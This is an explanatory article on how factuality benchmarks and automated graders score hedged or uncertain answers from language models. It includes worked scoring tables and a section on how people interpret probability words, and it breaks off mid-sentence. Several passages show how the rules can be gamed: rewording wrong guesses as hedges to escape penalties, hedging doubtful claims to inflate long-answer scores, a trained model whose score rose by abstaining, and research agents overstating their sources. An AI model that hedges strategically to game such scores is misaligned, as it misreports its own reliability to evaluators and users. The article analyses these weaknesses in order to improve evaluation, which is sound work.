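One of the prompt's examples does contain a hedge. The question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. The model replies that it is not aware of who proposed it, "but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The label is "not attempted" because the model stated that it doesn't know.

By the same reasoning, if Paris is wrong, "I don't know, but it could have been Paris" scores 0 while "I think it was Paris" scores −1. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with "I think it was ..." and gets 60 right. It scores 60 − 40 = 20. Now suppose it rewords its 30 least confident answers as "I don't know, but it could have been ...". If 10 of those were right and 20 wrong, it has 50 right answers and 20 wrong ones left, and scores 30.

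A model that abstained on those 30 questions would also score 30. In that respect the rule is fair, since the model that guesses gets no credit for its 10 right guesses either. But its user sees 20 wrong guesses that the abstaining model's user doesn't, and the score doesn't reflect this difference.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above 0, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 at its highest setting and gets 79% of the questions right. These figures imply that it answers about 12% wrongly and gives partial answers or abstains on the remaining 9% or so, which means that even the leading model is wrong on more than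 half of the questions it doesn't get right.

The score also has some influence beyond this leaderboard, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the benchmark as one of the nine evaluations in its general index of model ability.

### Seven hedged answers under four rules

The table applies the four sets of rules to the question "Which city hosted the 1960 Summer Olympics?" A dagger (†) marks a label inferred from a rule's general wording. For the other labels, a specific rule or worked example covers that kind of answer.

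| Response | TruthfulQA (2021) | SimpleQA (2024) | SimpleQA Verified (2025) | AA-Omniscience (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it was Rome" | 0.8, true | Correct | Correct | Correct † |
| "I think it was Paris" | 0.2, false | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect † |
| "I don't know, but it could have been Rome" | 0.8, true † | Correct † | Correct † | Not attempted |
| "I don't know, but it could have been Paris" | 0.2, false † | Incorrect | Incorrect | Not attempted |
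| "It was either Paris or Rome" | 0.8, true † | Incorrect | Not attempted | Incorrect † |
| "Paris or Rome, but more likely Rome" | 0.8, true † | Incorrect † | Correct | Correct † |
| "Somewhere in Italy, I think" | 0.8, true † | Not attempted | Not attempted | Partially correct † |

All four give the same grade only in the first two rows. For the answers that begin with "I don't know" and then name a city, the two SimpleQA prompts base the grade on the city, while AA-Omniscience bases it on the opening words.

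Several of the inferred labels could easily be different. "It was either Paris or Rome" passes under TruthfulQA because it is literally true, but TruthfulQA also has a label for mixtures of truth and falsehood, which scores 0.1. The AA-Omniscience label for "Somewhere in Italy" is also doubtful, because the benchmark requires a partially correct answer to be "nearly complete". In one of its examples, "1.5" is incorrect where the reference answer is "1.5.0".

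None of the four has a rule for percentages. "Paris, 60% sure" is probably equivalent to "I think it was Paris". "There's a 10% chance it was Paris" is harder to classify. It doesn't commit to Paris, so under the 2025 SimpleQA rule it should be graded as not attempted. But the 2024 prompt lists "it is possible that" among the hedges that don't excuse a wrong answer, so a grader who followed it closely might mark the response incorrect.

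### Telling models to guess

How often graders face such cases depends on the model's instructions. The instructions for AA-Omniscience encourage abstention by stating that if the model doesn't know, "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs *SimpleQA Verified* separately and, by contrast, encourages models to guess. Since 27 August 2026, it has added a note to each question saying that wrong answers carry no penalty and asking for a single best guess. The note begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". Epoch AI chose the wording after trying nine versions on 12 models.

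Before the change, models differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the models Epoch AI retested after it, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Evidently many of the models had been declining questions they could have guessed at.

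Epoch AI uses the grading prompt from *SimpleQA Verified* but reports only the percentage of correct answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing. That percentage is a sensible measure of how much a model knows, but it doesn't show whether the model recognises the limits of its knowledge. Most hedges don't affect it either, since "Rome" and "I think it was Rome" both count as correct.

### How reliably graders apply the rules

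To check the automated grader, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each label, and disagreed with the grader on only two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect, but 15 of the 56 were the grader's mistakes. Both checks suggest an error rate of around 1% or 2%, although Wei and colleagues say they did no formal study.

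Haas and colleagues collected responses from several models, graded each one ten times with the 2024 prompt at a setting that makes the grader's output unusually random, and read the responses on which the ten grades disagreed most. Four patterns recurred. In two of them, the grader was inconsistent about whether the answer was right, for example because a number was only approximately correct. In the other two, it was inconsistent about whether the model had attempted an answer.

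Hedges and soft refusals were one of these last two patterns. Asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the series doesn't give an exact number but makes clear that he had been there for a very long time. The reference answer is 7. The reply doesn't give that number but falsely claims that no precise figure exists, so a grader could reasonably label it either "incorrect" or "not attempted".

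The two findings are compatible. Wei and colleagues estimated how often the grader makes mistakes on ordinary responses, most of which were probably easy to classify, while Haas and colleagues searched for the hardest responses and made the grader more erratic than usual. Together, the findings suggest that errors are rare overall but concentrated among hedged and evasive answers. A 1% error rate is therefore reassuring when comparing two models that nearly always give a plain answer, but less so when one model hedges constantly.

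Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to replace the human graders of TruthfulQA. It agreed with them on 90–96% of answers from most of the models, but it also tended to misclassify qualified answers. The graders for *The FACTS Leaderboard* can choose a fourth label, "unknown", if they can't determine whether a response matches the reference, and the final score averages three grades for each response. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't help if the grader misreads the same hedge all three times.

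People find these judgements difficult too. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had two raters classify the wording of answers from five models as hedged, qualified or assertive. Their agreement on a shared sample was only 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After rereading the definitions, the raters scored the sample again and agreed on every response. That is a large improvement, and Sadi and colleagues kept no record of how the disagreements were resolved, so the first figure may be a better guide to how difficult the task is.

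Agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that their labels are right. The study used questions with a key detail missing, and models often responded by asking for it. Under the study's rules, such a reply was an abstention, but both raters marked all 19 of these replies in the shared sample incorrect. Sadi and colleagues found the problem when they checked the labels against the rules, and changed 247 of the 1,420 labels for factual questions. Replies that offered a candidate answer kept their original labels.

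One way to avoid inconsistent judgements is to use a mechanical rule. *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering over Korean policy reports, searches for set phrases to separate clean refusals from hedges and answers. The rule followed a test in which a model grader's verdicts on abstention matched those of human raters in only 45 of 80 cases. It always gives the same label to the same text, but it is crude. A response with the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" normally counts as a clean refusal if it has fewer than 400 characters and as a hedge otherwise, so a long-winded refusal is labelled a hedge.

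## What happens to hedges when a long answer is split into claims

When an answer is short, the grader at least sees its hedges. Another model usually splits a long answer into atomic claims before grading, and the grader checks those claims instead of the answer itself. Any hedge lost in the split can't affect the score.

Suppose a model writes "Paris possibly hosted the 1960 Summer Olympics, and I think they opened in August." The month is right, but the host city was Rome. Whether this counts as one false claim or none depends on how the splitter handles "possibly."

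### How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore work

FActScore came first, in 2023. Its program cuts each biography into sentences and uses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to break each sentence into independent facts. For each fact, it retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and uses a model to judge whether the fact is true or false. Min and colleagues also had people do the work by hand. These annotators corrected InstructGPT's splits, dividing facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

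SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends this to other topics. After the split, a model rewrites each claim to make sense on its own (replacing "he" with a name, for instance), then removes any classified as not relevant enough to check. SAFE checks the remaining claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. When Song and colleagues applied SAFE to five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of the claims, over half of which were relevant.

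Their own method, VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts claims in a single step. For each sentence, the splitter is given the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence, but it takes claims only from the sentence itself. It is supposed to extract only verifiable claims, meaning events or states that outside evidence could confirm or refute. A claim counts as supported only if the search results back every part of it. Three raters compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, they were looking for lists with plenty of verifiable content and little else, and weren't checking whether the hedges had survived.

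These methods are still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. *Beyond Precision* (2026) directly uses VeriScore's extraction procedure and adds a measure of recall that gives important facts more weight.

### Where "possibly" and "I think" go

The FActScore prompt has no rule about hedges. It consists of eight worked examples, all built on unhedged statements of fact, such as a sentence about an actor's film debut. A splitter that follows them will probably turn the Olympic sentence into "Paris hosted the 1960 Summer Olympics" and "The 1960 Summer Olympics opened in August". SAFE reuses this prompt with a short task description in front, so it has no rule about hedges either.

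VeriScore's prompts don't mention "possibly" or "I think" either, but they do tell the splitter to leave out opinions and hypotheticals. "I think they opened in August" looks like an opinion, although the date can be checked. In one of the printed examples, a sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and adds that NBA history might have been different had he played elsewhere. The model answer keeps only the quotation. Nobody could check that speculation about what never happened, but the example could easily lead a splitter to drop "It might have been Paris" as well.

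So a hedged claim can meet one of three fates:

- **Stripping.** The splitter removes the hedge, and the grader checks "Paris hosted the Games".
- **Exclusion.** The splitter treats the sentence as unverifiable and extracts nothing from it.
- **Literal checking.** The splitter keeps the hedge, and the grader checks "Paris possibly hosted the Games" as worded.

Stripping changes what the model claimed. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose a test that exposes this: if the source text is true, every claim extracted from it must be true as well. "Paris possibly hosted the Games" can be true, on the possibility reading, when "Paris hosted the Games" is false, so the stripped claim fails. (On the claim reading, where "possibly" only signals doubt, it passes.)

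The paper's own extraction method, Claimify, could have the same problem. It removes the unverifiable parts of a sentence before splitting it into claims, so it might well reduce "I think they opened in August" to "they opened in August".

When splitting removes a hedge in this way, any resulting error counts against the model that wrote the answer. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) found that FActScore results depend on the splitting method in general, because the metric attributes all missing support to the model even when the splitter caused it. FActScore's human annotators had some protection against this because they were told to read each fact in the context of its original sentence, but the automatic checker gets only the fact and the retrieved passages.

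Admissions of ignorance are also sometimes counted as claims. PerplexityAI wrote in one biography that Zamfir Arbore's life was not well documented and that there was little information about him. This was recorded in the data as an unsupported fact.

Literal checking preserves the wording, but hedged claims can then be hard to grade. If the search results list Rome as the host, whether "Paris possibly hosted the Games" is supported depends on whose information "possibly" refers to, which philosophers haven't settled. VeriScore's annotators had a smaller version of this problem with a claim that parents "can" choose traits such as eye colour. Two marked it as supported, but the third objected that, according to the search results, parents only potentially "could".

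Another option is to separate a claim from its qualifications and grade both. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) does this for details such as dates and exclusions. "France has a population of 64.5 million" is one unit and "as of 2026" is another, so an error in the date affects only the second unit's grade. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its average error against human scores was about 4–10% smaller than VeriScore's.

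Their types of qualifier include time, place, cause, sequence and source, but not certainty. If a splitter did attach "possibly" as a qualifier and the grader found fault only with the city, "Paris possibly hosted the Games" would get one unit out of two. That would be a sort of partial credit, but more or less accidental, because the score wouldn't depend on how much doubt "possibly" conveys.

### Ten claims under three treatments

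VeriScore's combined score for precision and recall, F1@K, shows how much the choice matters. With *n* for the number of extracted claims, *S* for the number of supported ones and *K* for the number needed for full recall, it simplifies to

F1@K = 2*S* / (*n* + max(*S*, *K*)).

In this example, an answer has 10 claims, 6 true and 4 false, and *K* is 8. The search results are assumed to support every true claim and no false one. Without hedges, the answer scores 12 / (10 + 8), or 0.67. The table shows how the score changes when the model adds "possibly" to some or all of the claims. The last column assumes a lenient grader who accepts every "possibly" claim as true.

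| Claims with "possibly" | Stripping | Exclusion | Literal checking, all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The 4 false ones | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 3 true and 2 false | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| The 6 true ones | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| All 10 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |

If hedges are stripped when an answer is split into claims, they have no effect on the score. A model that hedges only its doubtful claims scores the same as one that makes the same claims but hedges at random.

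Exclusion rewards a model for hedging its false claims. If it hedges only the 4 false ones, the 6 claims left to grade are all true, so precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.86. If it hedges everything, no claims are left to grade and the score is 0. But exclusion treats a hedged claim as if the model had never written it, so an incorrect "possibly Paris" and a correct "possibly Rome" both have the same effect on the score as leaving the claim out.

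In the formula, removing a claim lowers the denominator by 1, and also lowers the numerator by 2 if the claim was true. So as long as *S* is no larger than *K*, hedging one more claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is less than half the current score. At a score of 0.67, that threshold is about one in three. A model that is 40% sure of a claim would therefore have a higher expected score if it stated the claim plainly, even though the claim is probably wrong.

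Lenient literal checking is the easiest treatment to exploit by hedging everything, because it gives the answer with 10 hedges a perfect score. A strict grader could instead reject every "possibly" claim because no search result contains one. The answer with 10 hedges would then score 0, and the answer that hedges only its 4 false claims would score 0.67, the same as it would without hedges.

Excluding hedged claims can also lower *K*. Because *K* is a median over all the models' answers, it falls for every model if the models in a comparison hedge a lot. If it fell from 8 to 6, the answer with 4 hedged errors would score 1 instead of 0.86. An answer's score can therefore depend on how much other models hedge.

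The label "uncertain" needs similar care because it can describe either the answer or the evidence. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) tests systems that answer from partly unreliable sources. When it grades a whole answer, it gives an "uncertain" one 0.25, on the grounds that a hedged answer still conveys some information. When it splits the answer into claims, it gives an "uncertain" claim 0. There the label means the grader could not verify the claim against trusted evidence, however confidently the model stated it.

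### LoGU: leaving uncertain claims out of the count

Exclusion can also be deliberate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to express uncertainty at specific points in long answers, and they needed measures that would not punish the models for doing so. They sort atomic claims into those that outside evidence supports, those that it refutes, and those with an expression of uncertainty, and report three numbers:

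- Factual accuracy is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and refuted claims together. Uncertain claims don't enter into it.
- Uncertain accuracy is the share of uncertain claims about which the model really is uncertain.
- The number of incorrect claims is a plain count of the refuted ones.

Yang and colleagues test whether a model really is uncertain about a claim by turning the claim into a short question, such as when a company was founded, and asking the same model. If the model answers incorrectly, its uncertainty counts as justified. A vague remark about somebody's "early life" doesn't count as justified, because it is too broad to help a reader.

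The training data came from the models' own answers. GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them as FActScore does. It then rewrote some of the refuted claims as expressions of uncertainty and reassembled the answer. The models were first trained to imitate these corrected answers. They were then trained to prefer the corrected answers to the originals, and to prefer the originals to versions that expressed uncertainty about facts the model had got right.

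| Model and dataset | Factual accuracy, before and after | Incorrect claims per answer, before and after | Uncertain accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 38.8% → 65.4% | 27.9 → 6.5 | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B, LongFact | 86.2% → 91.3% | 4.6 → 2.1 | 54.6% |
| Mistral 7B, WildHallu | 71.5% → 84.4% | 8.3 → 3.5 | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 51.9% → 71.4% | 20.4 → 4.8 | 70.9% |
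| Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 85.5% → 91.5% | 7.5 → 2.4 | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, WildHallu | 74.4% → 86.0% | 6.2 → 2.7 | 52.8% |

LongFact's questions cover 38 topics, and WildHallu's cover people and things that came up in real chatbot conversations. Simply telling Mistral to express uncertainty where it was unsure helped much less, raising its accuracy on biographies only to 43.6%, with 22.3 incorrect claims per answer.

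A model can raise its factual accuracy and reduce its count of incorrect claims by making fewer plain claims, so neither measure is a good guide alone. If the accuracy figures pool all the claims, they imply that the number of correct plain claims fell from about 18 to 12 in Mistral's biographies and from about 22 to 12 in Llama's. Mistral's biographies lost 21 incorrect claims and roughly 5 correct ones, which seems worthwhile. Llama's lost 16 incorrect claims and about 10 correct ones, which is harder to judge.

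Uncertain accuracy guards against indiscriminate hedging, but it needs a baseline. Before training, about 61% of Mistral's claims in biographies were wrong, compared with 14% on LongFact. If Mistral fails short questions at similar rates, then expressing uncertainty at random would score around 61% on biographies and 14% on LongFact. The 54.6% on LongFact is therefore arguably the more impressive result, even though almost half of the expressions of uncertainty were misplaced or too vague.

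LoGU's typical expression of uncertainty is an abstention about one detail, rather than a hedged claim such as "I think it was Paris". In its main rewrite example, a claim that somebody was born on 15 August 1974 becomes "I am not sure when [a person] was born", which no longer gives a date. Excluding this sentence from factual accuracy is uncontroversial because it contains nothing to refute. Excluding "I think she was born on 15 August 1974" is more open to dispute, since the reader still comes away with a date.

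### How far to trust the resulting scores

A larger problem is that scores from measures like these depend heavily on the set-up. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five published methods for making models more factual (LoGU was not one of them), but could not fully reproduce any. They then trained the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with each method and used VeriScore to grade the long answers. Apart from two results on long answers, no method was significantly better than the base model on any of the four datasets.

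The choice of evidence source, *K* and grading model each changed the results more than any of the methods did. The treatment of hedges was not among the settings varied, but in the ten-claim example it moves the score by up to a third of the scale, even when a model hedges exactly the right claims. How the splitter handles words like "possibly" could easily decide a comparison between a model that hedges and one that doesn't.

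KnowRL, one of the five methods, trains a model with a reward of 2 points for a right answer, 1 for an explicit abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on SimpleQA, it abstained on most questions, yet its reported score rose from 2.0 to 5.7. They attribute the rise to the metric, which excludes refusals. A metric that excludes hedged claims would likewise let a model raise its score by hedging.

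VeriScore also gives credit for true claims that have nothing to do with the question. Filtering these out lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers.

### Telling an omission from a contradiction

Some newer benchmarks start from the facts that a good answer should contain. GAMUT, which Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) present in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Each comes with a checklist of facts, and for every item the grader decides whether the answer meets it, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. With *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* for the number of items in each category, the score for a group of equally important items is

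(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*).

A missing fact adds nothing, while a contradicted one subtracts two points and counts double in the denominator. The final score is a weighted average in which essential facts count for 60%, valuable ones for 30% and background for 10%. Chen and colleagues separate missing facts from contradicted ones because, with a single "not met" verdict, a cautious answer would be scored the same as a confidently wrong one.

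The checklist is fixed in advance, so a model can't shrink the denominator by hedging or saying less. But none of the four verdicts is meant for a hedged contradiction. Suppose an answer meets 6 of 10 equally important items and gets the other 4 wrong, each time with an "I think". If the grader marks those 4 as contradictions, the score is −2/14, or −0.14. If the grader treats them as omissions because they are hedged, the score is 0.6. The best of the 14 models in the original evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%, so how a grader treats "I think" could affect scores more than most differences between models do.

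*AgenticFinBench* (2026), from NashNova Research, instead repairs mistakes after the split. It has 230 financial tasks drawn from real requests. Its splitter must keep each claim's key qualifiers. An auditor then looks for support in the record of what the AI system retrieved and calculated and, where necessary, in outside sources. A claim counts as a hallucination only if it lacks support in the record and conflicts with outside evidence. Missing support alone would be a poor criterion, since 43% to 91% of the claims it flagged turned out to be true.

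Before a refuted claim lowers the score, the auditor compares the refuting evidence with the full response and withdraws the refutation if the evidence doesn't contradict what the response asserted. Suppose a response says that profits could fall if interest rates rise, and the splitter writes "Profits will fall". A company forecast of higher profits would refute the extracted claim but not the original sentence, so the auditor would withdraw the refutation. The claim then becomes "unverified" rather than "verified", which seems right because nobody has shown that the original sentence was true.

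The second look ensures that the auditor judges the model's own words, not a paraphrase that has already lost the hedge. The auditor must still decide what "I think profits fell last year" asserts. If profits rose, an auditor who adopts the claim reading will let the refutation stand, and one who adopts the belief reading will withdraw it.

Under the full audit, the system that led when graders used only question-specific criteria lost 7.58 points and dropped to fourth place.

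### When the model drops the source's hedge

A splitter that turns "possibly X" into "X" makes the model look more confident than it was. Models also overstate their sources. For example, a study may find that a treatment works in some patients, and a report citing it may say simply that the treatment works. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support it, but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

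Ordinary claim checking tends to miss this, because a grader looking for support will find some and mark the claim as supported. Stripping hedges makes the problem worse, since a careful report that says "may work" and a careless one that says "works" produce the same atomic claim.

SmoothScore, a method by Singha Roy and colleagues, extracts a report's main conclusions with their stated confidence, scope and qualifications intact. One agent then searches the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The pipeline groups the findings by topic, and a model rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing.

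One of their examples is the conclusion that a certain way of generating images "appears more promising" than a design centred on Stable Diffusion, an image model. Some of the cited papers support this, but in one of them the favoured approach scores higher than a version of Stable Diffusion in human ratings and lower on an automatic benchmark. The hedge "appears" doesn't convey that the result depends on the test. A faithful version would have to narrow the claim as well as soften it.

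At least 22% of conclusions were materially smoothed for each of the seven systems on each of the four sets of research questions. GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6 did best, with average scores between 1.66 and 1.95 (lower is better). On the largest set, 51.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's conclusions and 59.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's scored 3 or more. Gemini Deep Research did worst, with 85–93% of its conclusions scoring 3 or more, depending on the set, and 22–35% scoring 4 or 5.

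These ratings come from a model, and an agent told to find counter-evidence will usually find some. Even so, 37–59% of Luna's conclusions got the best possible score.

The systems don't read much of what they cite, and this is a more likely contributor to the problem than the number of documents they cite. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that engaging with the full documents can reduce smoothing. Systems that cite more documents do tend to smooth more, but within a single system the correlation is close to zero (0.03), so citing more doesn't seem to cause the problem by itself.

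## How people and automated graders read hedge words

If a hedge reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, the evaluator has to decide by how much. "Almost certainly Paris" should presumably lose more points than "possibly Paris" when the correct answer is Rome. To apply that rule, an evaluator needs a number for each phrase, or at least a ranking. Intelligence analysts and psychologists were trying to produce such numbers long before language models existed.

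### The numbers people attach to words

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had assumed considerably lower odds. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the other members of the board behind the report had agreed on the phrase too, but the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

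Kent's remedy was a small fixed vocabulary. A first attempt started with 11 phrases and gave each a number, but the evidence in intelligence work was too weak to support such fine distinctions. Kent then started from the numbers instead and kept five levels:

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
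| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent treated "we believe" as a synonym for "probable" and wanted "we think" to mean the same if it caught on. On his scale, "I think it was Paris" would convey roughly 75% confidence. He gave "may", "might" and "perhaps" no number because he reserved them for things whose odds nobody could estimate.

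A colleague tested whether people actually used the words this way. David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who chose a percentage for each of 41 expressions. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people answered within 10 points of the most common figure. These are some of the analysts' results:

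| Wording | Most common answer | Share within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Readers agree more about what "probably" means than about "believe" and "possibly", which are close to the hedges that cause graders the most trouble. Disagreement about "possibly" may be larger than the table shows, because when someone marked a range, Wark recorded only its midpoint. A person who thought "possibly" could mean anything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50% and counted as agreeing with the majority.

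Context helps a little. When "believe" appeared in a sentence from an intelligence report, the most common answer rose from 70% to 80%. For one such sentence, 76% of the analysts were within 10 points of that figure.

These were professionals who wrote or read estimates. For ordinary readers, the best-known evidence concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its reports use a fixed scale on which, for example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability its authors had intended. One group saw only the words, a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and a third saw a numerical range next to the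 term in every sentence. The middle column of results below combines the first two groups.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, words only | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences gave no numbers, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean the same as "unlikely". Readings also varied widely, and a quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Access to the table of definitions helped only slightly, but putting numerical ranges in the sentences reduced the share of readings outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%.

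People's readings of hedge words were too close to the middle of the probability scale. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's average reading of "very unlikely" as 41%, and describes later studies by Budescu that found the same pattern in a nationally representative American sample and in many other countries.

Each volunteer interpreted a term in much the same way from sentence to sentence, so the spread in interpretations comes from stable differences between people rather than from careless answers. Averaging over enough readers should therefore give evaluators a fairly dependable number for a word, though that number won't describe any particular reader very well.

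### Turning hedges into numbers automatically

Surveys are too slow for scoring thousands of responses, so one alternative is to have a language model rate each response for decisiveness, meaning how confident it would sound to a human reader. According to Liu and Cohan, existing studies of whether models hedge honestly depend on such ratings.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) to score how confident a response sounds, from 0 to 100. The prompt tells them to judge only tone and wording, and not to use their own knowledge of whether the sentence is true. Sentences with no hedge should score close to 100 and random guesses close to 0. The models also get a list of hedges with the average and spread of the scores that people gave them. Each model rates a response three times, which gives nine scores.

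Under one of the prompt's rules, the judge should give a score close to 100 to a response that firmly states there isn't enough information to answer. That makes sense as a measure of tone, but an evaluator who multiplied a penalty by this score would treat a firm abstention like a confident claim. To avoid this, evaluators need to remove abstentions before applying the penalty.

The human scores come from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a language model a question and its correct answer and asked for 50 ways to express the answer, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to refusal. People then rated how confident the sentences sounded.

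On this benchmark, the three judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.85 with the human ratings, which is strong for such small models. But the reference hedges in the prompt came from the same research as the ratings used for the test, which gave the judges some help. Correlation also measures only whether the judges rank sentences as people do. Judges that scored every sentence 20 points too high would have the same correlation, but any penalty based on their scores would be too large.

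### Building a lexicon of hedges

The other approach is to work out a value for each hedge in advance and look it up. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, from May 2026, treats that value as a whole distribution, because readers disagree. Its lexicon takes four steps to build:

1. **Collect the hedges.** Language models list words and phrases for every degree of confidence, from "I have no idea" and "my random guess is" to "without a doubt". (The main text credits Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with the list, while the appendix mentions only the Claude model.)
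2. **Put each hedge into sentences.** Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, writes 20 sentences for each hedge by rewriting statements such as "The neighbour is home" or "The movie is good". It must add the hedge and no other sign of doubt. Nobody can check these statements without more context, so a judge can't be swayed by knowing whether they are true.
3. **Score the sentences.** The three small judges rate every sentence three times, again with the human scores as a reference. This gives up to 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 scores per hedge.
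4. **Fit a curve.** The scores are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and a standard statistical method (maximum likelihood) finds the Beta distribution that fits them best.

A Beta distribution describes how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density at a value *x* is proportional to

*x*^(α − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(β − 1).

The mean is α / (α + β), and a larger α + β means the scores cluster more tightly around it. Suppose one hedge has a fit of α = 6 and β = 4, and another has α = 1.2 and β = 0.8. Both have a mean of 0.6, but the standard deviation is about 0.15 for the first and 0.28 for the second. An evaluator could fairly safely treat the first hedge as "60% sure". The second is more like Kent's "serious possibility", where the average hides quite different interpretations.

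The lexicon is mainly meant to help models choose hedges. Given a target confidence, the system finds the 30 hedges whose mean confidence is closest to it, picks the five whose full distributions match best, and passes them to a model that rewrites the answer. An evaluator can use the lexicon in reverse, looking up the confidence that a hedge in a response conveys.

Used that way, it has some weaknesses. The spread is supposed to represent disagreement among readers, but no people score the sentences in step 3. It combines differences between three models, random variation in their answers and differences between the 20 sentences, so there's no reason to expect it to equal the spread among human readers. A Beta distribution also can't have two separate peaks between 0 and 1. Wark found two peaks in the analysts' answers for "serious possibility", which suggests that two groups of readers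 understood the phrase differently. A fitted curve would merge the two peaks into one.

Looking up a hedge word in a lexicon also ignores the rest of the sentence. Real answers combine hedges ("I'm not certain, but it was very likely Paris"), and a lexicon has no entry for most combinations. This is presumably why *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses its judges rather than its lexicon to measure how confident a finished response sounds.

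How confident a hedge sounds to readers is a separate measure from how confident the model was. Liu and Cohan tried to predict a model's confidence from the hedge it used. For GPT-5, predictions based on the average confidence behind each hedge were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from other datasets. For all 13 models they tested, predictions were worse across datasets than within one. A table of a model's confidence when it uses "probably" would therefore need redoing for each kind of task, though a table of how readers interpret the word might carry over.

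### Do model graders hold hedges against an answer?

Hedge words can also affect judgements of correctness. When a grader only has to decide whether "I'm not sure, but it was Rome" names the right city, the opening words shouldn't matter. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024) tests whether they do.

The test used 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, that people had already marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with an expression of certainty ("I am confident that") and once with an expression of doubt ("I'm not sure, but"). The expressions were the 20 most common of each type in the output of recent models, and appeared in proportion to how often models use them. People checked that the results sounded natural. Five models, given the reference answer, then graded every version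 as correct or incorrect.

For the 1,000 answers by GPT-4, of which 844 were right, the expressions of doubt had these effects:

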